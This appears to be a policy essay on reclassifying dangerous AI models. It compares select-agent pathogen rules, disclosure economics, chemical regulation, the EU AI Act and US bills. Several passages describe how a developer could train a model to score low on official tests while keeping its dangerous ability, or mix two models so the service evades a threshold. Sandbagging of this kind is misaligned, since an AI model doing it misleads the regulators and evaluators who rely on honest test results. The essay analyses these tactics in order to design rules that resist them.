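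- It transfers the agent to a registered holder or destroys it on site within seven calendar days of identifying it. The limit is 30 days for botulinum neurotoxin and staphylococcal enterotoxins.
- It transfers or destroys the infected patient's specimens within seven calendar days after care ends.

The Health Secretary can set different time limits for transfer and destruction, and can relax reporting requirements in extraordinary circumstances such as a widespread outbreak. Laboratories that receive samples to check their own competence must report and dispose of them within 90 days.

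The rule for urgent reports has its own list of agents instead of referring to Tier 1, and the two lists no longer match. Nipah has been in Tier 1 since January 2025, but in August 2026 the eCFR text still did not require an immediate call about it. A drafter should write the list once and have every duty refer to it.

Under this rule, an honest laboratory may hold the agent for a week, knows whom to tell, and can continue its work afterwards. An uncleared tester whose model produces a plausible bomb design has no such assurance. A rule for models could similarly protect testers who secure the record and report the finding within a fixed time.

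A disposal requirement is harder to apply to AI models. Destroying a vial removes the germ, but deleting a transcript leaves the ability in the model's weights, and few companies would delete the weights of a valuable product. A developer may also lose sales by reporting a result, whereas the hospital has no stake in it. Finally, a laboratory can usually date its identification of a germ, but a model's ability may emerge over weeks of elicitation, so a rule with a seven-day limit would have to define when the seven days begin.

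### What the rules cost researchers

In 2010, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the effect on science. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the 2002 Act, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list. The figures come from Morse, and the last column is calculated from them.

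| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The study's main finding was a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research. But papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. After adjusting for that increase, the rise is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

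Even those figures are probably too high as estimates of the regulations' effect. Government funding for anthrax and Ebola research rose sharply after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding often makes a field produce less per dollar for a while. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Morse works for CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original controls, but these objections are fair, and the researchers acknowledged that their data were weak.

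Several feared harms did not appear. The total number of papers rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions had become gatekeepers. New researchers entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax research but not on Ebola research. In interviews, scientists said restrictions on transfers and laboratory access slowed collaboration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

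Some laboratories avoided the rules by destroying their samples. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed microbiologists and documented 13 episodes in which scientists destroyed viruses, bacteria or fungi. In KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011), Imperiale cautions that the survey can't show how common this was and may have missed cases. Old collections can be valuable, as influenza samples were when a new pandemic strain emerged in 2009. Morse replies that the programme worked hard to place unwanted cultures elsewhere, and that some collections may have disappeared for lack of money.

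### What the rules achieved for security

The rules were meant to keep dangerous agents from people with no good reason to have them, and to let prosecutors act against someone like Harris without relying on wire fraud. They clearly achieved the second aim. A fall in papers per dollar doesn't show that they failed, because making research cheaper was not one of their aims.

There is little evidence that the rules prevent theft. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses and releases, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers, a fungus sample that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility. These figures are reassuring, but they don't show how many thefts would have happened without the rules. A worker could also grow a little extra and take it home without leaving a gap in the inventory. The spores in the 2001 anthrax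 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, which is why the Tier 1 rules emphasize monitoring staff. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that these agents should be regulated, and they considered the staff security check the most effective part of the rules.

Casadevall and David Relman argue in *Microbial threat lists* that such lists may make society more vulnerable to biological attack, because they can hinder work on countermeasures. They accept that controls are useful for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and for germs that are hard to find there. Controls achieve much less for an agent that anyone with some training can isolate from soil or a sick animal. Closed AI model weights are like smallpox, because a thief would have to get them from one of a few holders. Published weights are more like a germ in the soil, because anyone can obtain them, and registering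 careful users would do little to control the rest.

### Listing models, capabilities or scores

The regulations exempt small amounts of toxin, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin per researcher, but no amount of a living germ, presumably because a few cells can become many. Model weights are similar to germs in this respect, because one stolen copy is as good as the original. Models differ from germs mainly in how quickly they change. Plague bacteria have killed people in much the same way for centuries, while a developer may replace a model within weeks and customers may adapt it in thousands of ways. Any list of controlled models would soon have to deal with a successor that differed slightly from the model officials had tested.

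The select agent lists already contain three kinds of entry that drafters could copy:

| What the entry specifies | Existing example | Effect on a slightly changed successor |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Ebola virus, including genetically modified forms | Controlled if it derives from the listed model, even if the change made it harmless |
| A capability | Coronavirus hybrids with added "virulence factors" | Controlled if it still has the capability, though the developer may be unsure |
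| A test score | Newcastle disease virus that scores 0.7 or more | Needs a new test, and may cross the line after a trivial change |

Entries that name specific models are the easiest to obey, since a company knows whether it holds the weights of Mythos 5. If the entry covered only that name, the developer could avoid the controls by releasing Mythos 5.1. Extending the entry to everything derived from the same weights, as the rules do for modified germs, would prevent this. But the entry still would not cover a model trained from scratch, however dangerous, or a rival's equivalent.

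A capability entry would cover both of those models without anyone updating the list. But each developer would have to decide whether a general phrase describes its product, and a cautious company will read that phrase more broadly than a careless one. CDC had the same problem with virulence factors.

The entry for Newcastle disease, a poultry infection, shows how a law can use a test score. As Morse describes it, a strain counts as virulent if it reaches 0.7 on an index of how badly it harms day-old chicks, or if one of its proteins has a sequence typical of virulent strains. Failing to find that sequence does not prove the strain harmless. An AI rule could likewise cover any model with either a high score or another strong sign of danger, without treating one reassuring result as proof of safety. Unlike a virus, however, an AI model has an owner who could gain from keeping its score just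 below the threshold. The developer could train the model to do worse on the official test with little loss of the underlying ability.

The most workable list would probably name particular model versions and their derivatives. Each entry would give the model's dangerous capability as the reason for listing it, with test scores as the main evidence. A lightly modified successor would stay under control until its developer showed that the dangerous ability was gone. Developers could bear that burden only if officials decided quickly. The select agent rules set no deadline for deciding on a weakened strain, but they give the Health Secretary 14 days to rule on an exemption for an experimental medicine once the application is complete. A developer that updates its model every month would need a deadline close to 14 days.

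## Why a reclassification rule can lead developers to test less

If a company can lose its product because of a bad test result, it has a financial incentive to avoid getting one. It can spend less on testing, test later or leave out a subject that might produce a bad result, and its report will still be true, though incomplete.

### Five kinds of under-evaluation

| Form | What the developer does | Visible sign in a published report |
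|---|---|---|
| No test | Never examines a dangerous field | The report covers hacking and skips biology, or there is no report |
| Weak elicitation | Uses plain prompts, few tools and a small budget | No figures for tokens, attempts or expert hours; scores only with safeguards running |
| Late tests | Tests after release, or tests an early version and sells a later one | Test dates after the release date; a version number that doesn't match the product |
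| Narrow questions | Picks tasks that avoid the worrying step | Written exams only; a "pass" with no score; old tests that every recent model finds easy |
| Unreported results | Runs the test and leaves out the result | A test from the last report has vanished; an average with no separate scores |

A reviewer can use each of these signs to decide what to ask for next, but none of them proves bad faith. A small company may not employ a biologist, and a responsible one may hold back details that would help an attacker.

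Weak tests also delay the warning that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) assume that testers judge a system by the most dangerous thing they have seen it do, so their estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold is e^(−rg), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and g is how far past the threshold the model has gone.

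With r = 1 and g = 1, testers fail to notice that the model has crossed the threshold 37% of the time. If the developer halves the sensitivity, testers miss it 61% of the time, and the model has to get twice as far past the threshold before they are as likely to notice as before. The units are abstract, and Bova and colleagues accept that such figures are hard to estimate for real tests.

### Why sellers usually publish good results

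Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately argued in 1981 that sellers will reveal what they know even if no law requires it. In Grossman's paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the seller discloses everything.

Suppose ten developers each know how good their safeguards are, on a scale from 1 to 10, and can prove it for free. The developer with a 10 publishes its score, because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. The remaining developers now average 5, so the developer with a 9 publishes too. This continues until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this "unravelling".

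*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind the argument, including that sellers know their own quality, that proving it costs nothing, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, which they often fail to do. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory game by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on what they believed about the players on the other side.

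Unravelling also fails when a seller may not have the information buyers want. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies company managers who might or might not have learned something about their firm's value. Investors can't tell a manager who has no news from one who is hiding bad news, so they don't assume the worst, and managers can keep moderately bad news to themselves. If half the developers in the example had never tested their safeguards, a company with a 3 could stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

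An AI company's claim that it doesn't know what its model can do is believable, because an outsider can't easily tell how hard the company has tried to bring out the model's full ability.

### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

A legislature that also wants unfavorable results could require companies to publish everything they find. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, a working paper that led to a 1985 journal article, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) found that such a rule can reduce testing. In their model, a test is free and buyers can't see whether the seller has run it. Without a disclosure rule, nobody believes a seller who claims not to have tested, so the seller may as well test and publish. When the law requires sellers to publish every result, buyers can infer that a seller who publishes nothing hasn't tested. They then assume average quality, so a seller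 who prefers that to the gamble of testing can skip the test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a similar result for tests that cost money. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the company earns $100 million if it proves safe, $20 million if it proves dangerous and $50 million if nobody knows. If the company must publish the test result, it earns $60 million on average by testing, which is $10 million more than it earns without testing, so it will pay up to $10 million for the test.

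If the company is allowed to keep quiet, it earns perhaps $45 million by doing so, whether or not it has tested, because buyers are a little suspicious of silence. Testing brings in $72.5 million on average, because the company publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. It will now pay up to $27.5 million for the test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test always has some value to the company, even if it must disclose the result, because it can adjust its price accordingly. A reclassification rule can make that value negative. If a dangerous result would cost the company in the example $500 million instead of leaving it with $20 million, the company would lose $200 million on average by testing, and would give up as much as $250 million to avoid learning the result.

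Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is voluntary, firms withhold bad results, but they also run more tests and therefore publish more good results. That is a weak reason to let AI developers withhold bad results, since the purpose of a reclassification rule is to act on them.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that people have too much incentive to investigate when they can keep the results to themselves, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal when the owner already knows more than the buyer before investigating. AI developers normally do know more, because they have watched the model through training and often used it internally for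 weeks.

Liability for harm can restore a developer's incentive to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory disclosure then makes no difference, because customers know they will be compensated and the company wants to know the risk so that it can set its price. Under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it was careless, compulsory disclosure again discourages testing. The victims in their analysis are customers, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly be strangers who couldn't show which AI model the attacker had used, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

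Heavier penalties for hiding results can also discourage testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that can run a trial of its product and an agency that inspects the firm and fines it for concealing the results. Stricter enforcement reduces concealment but makes the firm less likely to run the trial. This is partly because people think better of a product when an inspection finds nothing, so the firm has less to lose by having no evidence. In most of the paper's examples, enforcement still did more good than harm, though the best fine was sometimes below the maximum. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, likewise points out that a seller can avoid liability for silence either by disclosing information or by never acquiring it.

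### A developer's decision in numbers

A simple formula shows how large the incentive can be. A developer tests if

V − c ≥ p[L − d(L + F)]

where

- V − c is the net value of testing to the developer: what it gains from safer products and more confident customers, minus the cost;
- p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold;
- L is the loss from reclassification;
- d is the chance that outsiders find out if the developer hasn't tested;
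- F is the fine for having sold such a model untested.

A developer that tests can expect to lose pL. One that doesn't can expect to lose pd(L + F), because it loses only if the model is dangerous and somebody else discovers it. The right-hand side is the difference, which is the extra loss a developer can expect from testing.

Suppose testing is worth $50 million to a developer, its model has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, reclassification would cost $2 billion, outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out if the developer doesn't test, and there is no fine. Testing then adds 0.3 × ($2 billion − $0.4 billion), or $480 million, to the expected cost of reclassification. That is more than testing is worth, so the developer doesn't test.

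| Change from the starting case | Price of knowing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480m | No |
| Reclassification costs $200m | $48m | Yes |
| Outsiders have an 80% chance of finding out | $120m | No |
| Reclassification costs $500m, outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, and the fine is $170m | $49.5m | Yes |
| The developer puts its chance of crossing the threshold at 3% | $48m | Yes |

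The 3% case is the most worrying because a developer that suspects a problem with its model won't test it, while one that is nearly sure its model is harmless will. The rule therefore produces reports mainly about the models that least need them.

If reclassification still costs $2 billion, the fine needed to make the developer test is about $7.2 billion when outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, and about $0.29 billion when they have an 80% chance. The EU's AI Act limits fines on developers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under such a limit, a company would need a turnover of about $240 billion to receive the larger fine and about $10 billion to receive the smaller one.

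The numbers are invented, and the formula makes several assumptions:

- The developer cares only about expected profit. Conscience, reputation with staff and fear of causing a disaster would all make it test more, unless one counts them in V.
- The test is accurate. In practice the developer may also fear a false alarm.
- Reclassification costs the same whoever discovers the danger, and happens equally soon. Outsiders usually take longer, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.
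- The developer reports what it finds.

Without the last assumption, the developer can also test and hide a bad result. If the only fine is for hiding, it will hide bad results as long as the fine is below about $830 million. Above that, it does better by not testing at all, which is the effect Dahm and colleagues describe. A fine for hiding results therefore needs a matching fine for not testing.

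### What chemical companies did

American chemical law provides a long record of how companies behave when they must disclose safety data but don't have to produce any. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies that wanted to make a new chemical to give the Environmental Protection Agency the safety data they already had, but it did not require them to run tests first. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of the notices companies submitted for new chemicals contained any health or safety test data.

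The agency could order tests, but it generally had to find first that the chemical might be dangerous, and it needed data to do that. GAO found that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

Strategic ignorance is one explanation for the missing data. Another is that many new chemicals sell in small quantities, and a full set of animal studies can cost more than the product will earn. Still, Matthews and Postlewaite's argument would predict this pattern.

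The same Act requires companies to report immediately any information that reasonably suggests a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered a partial amnesty to companies that had not done so. A company that searched its files and handed over old studies paid a set amount for each, up to $1 million in total. The ordinary penalty could reach $25,000 a day for each violation. More than 100 companies took part and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

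There were so many unreported studies that companies can't have known they had to disclose every one. "Substantial risk" is a vague phrase, and company lawyers had presumably read it narrowly. But the episode shows that a known, limited penalty can lead companies to disclose information that they had not disclosed under a heavy, uncertain one. An amnesty has a weakness as a model for AI, because it can only recover studies that exist. Companies that expect another amnesty also have less reason to report on time.

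Europe reversed the burden in 2006 with a law called REACH, whose principle is "no data, no market". Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the final deadline in 2018, but later checks found that many of the files were incomplete. Requiring data as a condition of sale evidently gets companies to submit something, but the regulator still has to check its quality.

### What AI developers have done

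The evidence from AI is thinner, and some of the clearest examples of hurried testing came before any government had restricted a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes safety testing, about three weeks later. Neither company risked losing its product if a test went badly, so competition is a likelier cause. Bova and colleagues also name competition as a driver of weak testing. A reclassification rule would add to the pressure to test less.

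OpenAI's nuclear test of o1 was also narrow, and nuclear research is the one field where the law already makes a finding awkward to possess. However, the company could not lawfully use secret questions by itself.

The evidence since the June 2026 control is mixed. Anthropic still published the unwelcome finding that Mythos 5.1 had passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But that threshold is Anthropic's own, and crossing it didn't take the model off the market. The control itself had also interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's testing.

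A decline in testing would be hard to see from outside, because companies publish the tests they ran and seldom mention the ones they considered and dropped. A regulator that wants to know whether its rule is discouraging tests should start now, before the rule takes effect, by recording testing budgets, expert hours and the fields that tests cover.

### Making it worthwhile to look

A law could address this by requiring the test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but regulators know too little to specify everything worth checking. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Similarly, if a law required a cyber test with only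 a small token budget, developers wouldn't have to find out what the model can do with a larger one. The law should therefore set minimum tests and require developers to investigate further when a result is close to the threshold.

Outside testers have less reason than developers to avoid bad news, provided the developer doesn't choose them. Dranove and Jin review what happens when those being rated choose the rater. Bond issuers select and pay the agencies that rate them, which may encourage generous ratings. If sellers can collect several ratings and publish only the best, the published ratings will be too high even when every agency is honest. Car emissions inspectors may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency brings in customers. A government could avoid much of this by assigning the tester, paying it from a levy on all developers, and requiring publication of every score.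 Outside testers still depend on the developer's help to bring out a model's full capabilities, so it makes sense for them to repeat and extend the developer's own tests instead of starting from scratch.

Presuming that an untested model has crossed the threshold changes the incentive most. In the starting case, a developer that doesn't test now loses $2 billion for certain, while one that tests has a 30% chance of losing it. Testing is now worth $1.45 billion to the developer. But the developer also now wants a test the model will pass. A test that misses half of all dangerous models would save it about $240 million compared with a thorough one, even with a 20% chance that outsiders find out later. The presumption should therefore cover poorly tested models too, so the rule must specify how much elicitation is enough.

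Applying such a presumption to every small model on the internet would be absurd. Heim and Koessler suggest that precautionary measures could depend on training computation, as long as regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary. Developers can't easily evade a computing threshold, because training with less computation generally makes a model less capable. A presumption limited to the largest models would still miss a small model with specialised virology capabilities.

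A milder first step reduces the developer's loss from reclassification. If crossing the threshold leads only to stronger filters and tighter security around the weights, reclassification might cost $200 million instead of $2 billion, and the developer in the example would choose to test. The margin is narrow, though. If developers see even a 10% chance that the mild step will lead to a $2 billion withdrawal, the expected loss from reclassification rises to $400 million and the expected cost of learning the result rises to $96 million, so they stop testing. Officials who want the mild step to work have to say in advance what would lead to a harsher one.

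Protecting developers that report findings promptly is cheaper because all others still face the full loss. Suppose a developer loses $500 million if it reports a finding and $2 billion if outsiders expose it. The net expected loss from testing falls to 0.3 × ($500 million − 0.2 × $2 billion), or $30 million, which is low enough that the developer tests even without the threat of a fine. The protection could include freedom from penalties, a fixed time to repair the safeguards, and a promise not to use the report as evidence of earlier negligence. Hospital laboratories that identify a listed germ and report it on time already receive similar protection.

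But officials can't promise to leave a dangerous product on sale. If the ability is severe and no filter reliably blocks it, the developer will lose the product whether it reported or not, so this protection is weakest for the most serious findings. A government could help by paying part of the cost of testing, or by compensating a company that reported promptly and still lost its product, though it would be hard to ask taxpayers to fund compensation on that scale.

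Whistleblower protection makes violations more likely to be discovered, so a much smaller fine can deter them. Employees know when a manager has cut a test short or told the biology team to stop. But they can more easily expose a hidden result, which leaves a file to show an official, than a decision not to test, which may leave only a conversation. Protecting whistleblowers without also penalising ignorance could therefore lead a cautious company to avoid producing results rather than hide them. Requiring a written test plan before training ends would give employees a document to compare with what the company did.

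No single remedy is enough. Combining a presumption against large untested models with a much lighter burden for developers that report promptly works best in the example. This approach doesn't depend on enormous fines, but it fails if the government accepts weak tests.

### Rules that developers can't easily game

A company that has to test its model has reason to influence how the test is designed. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of sellers who choose what to measure, finds that they tend to prefer simple pass-or-fail certificates, and that raising the standard can improve the information buyers get. An official should therefore ask for the score itself, because "below threshold" may describe a model that failed completely or one that nearly succeeded.

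*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a rule can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in, if the regulator sees only a sample of the service's behaviour. It proves that this is possible only if the set of non-compliant results includes its own boundary and any random mixture of non-compliant services also counts as non-compliant. If some mixtures count as compliant, a provider can combine two non-compliant models into a service that passes.

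Suppose a rule restricts any service that succeeds at more than 40% of hacking tasks or more than 40% of virology tasks. One model scores 60% on hacking and zero on virology, and another scores zero on hacking and 60% on virology. The rule would restrict either model on its own. But if a company sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined service scores 30% on each test and avoids the restriction. An attacker could repeat a request until the right model answered.

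Singh and colleagues say that checklists of separate thresholds usually have this weakness. The regulator can catch the mixture by limiting the sum of the two scores to 40%, but that limit also catches a single model that scores 25% on each and exceeds neither threshold. The regulator therefore has to accept either some evasion or some unfair restrictions.

Singh and colleagues also describe a licence that puts the burden of proof on the provider. The provider pays a fee to enter the market, and its permitted earnings grow as evidence of compliance accumulates. A non-compliant provider can't expect to recover the fee, so it stays out. In one experiment with image classifiers, the fee was 15 units and the cap on earnings was 250. The compliant provider reached the cap, while the non-compliant one never earned back its fee.

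The experiments covered fairness and misleading visual cues, which are much easier to sample than the ability to help make a pathogen. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the service only from outside, a limit the regulator shouldn't accept for dangerous abilities. Products such as Fable 5, which already hands some requests to an older model, show why a rule should require testing each underlying model separately. Such testing would expose the mixture at once.

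Keeping test questions secret usually helps too. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The simulation covers ordinary product quality, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses. With dangerous abilities, the developer would instead be trying to keep its score low. Secret questions make it harder to train a model to fail the official test while keeping the ability.

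### Who gains from exaggerating

Some companies would rather look dangerous, because hacking skill is also useful for repairing code and an alarming cyber result can therefore serve as an advertisement to software customers and investors. If the publicity from a striking result raised the net value of testing from $50 million to $500 million, the developer in the example would test even with $2 billion at stake. Before the June control, critics accused Anthropic of using alarming results to build its brand. Commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, and outside tests confirmed much of what the company had said about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits.

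There is no market for help with making a pathogen comparable to the one for cyber capabilities, so developers have more reason to neglect biology tests than cyber tests. A regulator with limited staff should therefore run its own biology tests first. It should also check a company's alarming cyber claims as carefully as its reassuring ones, and ask which older models failed the same task.

An established developer may also gain from a rule that it can afford to follow and a start-up can't. It could push for such a rule by warning that all models of a certain size are dangerous. Officials can guard against this by asking for evidence about particular models and by checking whether the company's own products fall just below the threshold it proposes.

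Rivals are a useful source of discoveries because they have expert staff and a motive to look, and they raise the chance that a careless developer gets caught, at no public cost. But they will mostly examine the market leader and ignore obscure companies, and they gain from making a minor flaw sound serious. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass behind the June control, was at once Anthropic's investor, its supplier and a developer of competing models, so its motives would be hard to guess. An official doesn't need to know them if the rule requires anyone who reports a rival to hand over the full prompts and outputs and run the same test on its own model.

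Officials also have an incentive to restrict models, even when nobody has a political motive. If an official leaves a model on sale and somebody uses it in an attack, an inquiry will name that official. If the official restricts a harmless model, the loss is spread over millions of users, few of whom will know who was responsible.

Over-restriction discourages testing because the developer has to consider the chance that officials will restrict the model, which may be higher than the chance that the model is dangerous. In the version of the example where reclassification costs $200 million, the developer tests because the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by $2 million. If officials also restrict one in ten of the harmless models whose results they see, that cost rises from $48 million to $62 million, and the developer stops testing.

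## Writing the trigger and the procedure, with a worked case

A reclassification rule has to specify in advance which finding starts the process and what officials must do next. The European Union already has such a procedure in force, two bills in Congress would create one, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. All four have gaps that a drafter can learn from.

### How the EU designates a model

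The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In deciding, it considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

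The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission publishes a list of the models in it.
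4. A developer whose model the Commission has designated by its own decision may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

The product stays on sale throughout, but its developer takes on testing, reporting and security duties. If an evaluation later raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require further measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly about postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses and did not change the designation procedure.

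Computation triggers the EU's presumption, so a developer can't avoid it by not testing. That is the procedure's best feature, but its timing is worse. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a developer's rebuttal, the designation has no end date, and six months is a long wait for a model that may have a successor within weeks. The criteria also mix danger with popularity, which suits a law about effects on a whole market but doesn't help an official decide what an alarming virology result means.

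### Who wants what in Washington

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block dangerous models, together with rules to prevent government overreach. Two days later, Commerce blocked two of Anthropic's own models. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would make independent safety tests mandatory for models above 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The government could then block or delay a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

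The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was narrower. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the leaked text, Commerce would have to prove to a federal court that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) says a court-ordered halt would last 45 days.

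Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, fairly answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. The change from a "significant" risk to an imminent one is substantive, and Cimino's explanation doesn't account for it.

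Critics compare the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model before having to defend the decision. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), wants to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road".

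The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so. The sponsors complain in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

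Both bills date from 23 July 2026. LegiScan (2026) lists the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| | Who can stop a model | What has to be true | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
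| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident has already happened outside testing | No limit stated |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | No limit stated |

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, and that the June controls may have been legitimate. But it calls for mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whatever law the government uses, because the power could be abused. Under unpublished rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's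 product while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested release its own.

Executive Order 14409 takes the remaining position, that testing should stay voluntary. This has some merit, because developers share more when they can't lose the product over a bad result, and officials can change a voluntary scheme without waiting for Congress. The difficulty comes when a developer refuses. In June the government fell back on export law, so developers now face a compulsory power anyway, without the procedural protections that a statute could provide.

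### The threshold and the comparison model

A threshold can describe harm or ability. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft describe harm, at the same level of 50 people or $1 billion. But tests produce scores, and no formula turns a 36.7% success rate on simulated attacks into a probability of a billion-dollar incident, so an official applying either text would have to guess. A better statute would define the harm and require the agency to publish the test results it will treat as evidence of that harm.

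"Imminent" is harder to apply, because a dangerous ability sits in the weights for as long as they exist, and a test can't show that anyone is about to use it. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to be present, but the harm doesn't have to be close. A publicly accessible model that could cause a disaster would then qualify immediately. A court might well read the word more strictly, so a drafter who wants a test result to be enough should leave out "imminent" and require that people outside the company can obtain the ability now.

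The bill is also unclear about how to compare a model's help with other sources. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A separate exclusion covers information available in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model like the one under review). Suppose anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help. Under the first provision, that help seems to be publicly available, but under the second, another model's answers seem not to count, so the two provisions could lead to opposite decisions about the same product.

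A clearer trigger for cyber might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

> A model version meets the trigger if, with the safeguards its customers face, it completes at least 30% of attempts on the published attack tests and at least twice the share that the best open-weight model completes under the same conditions.

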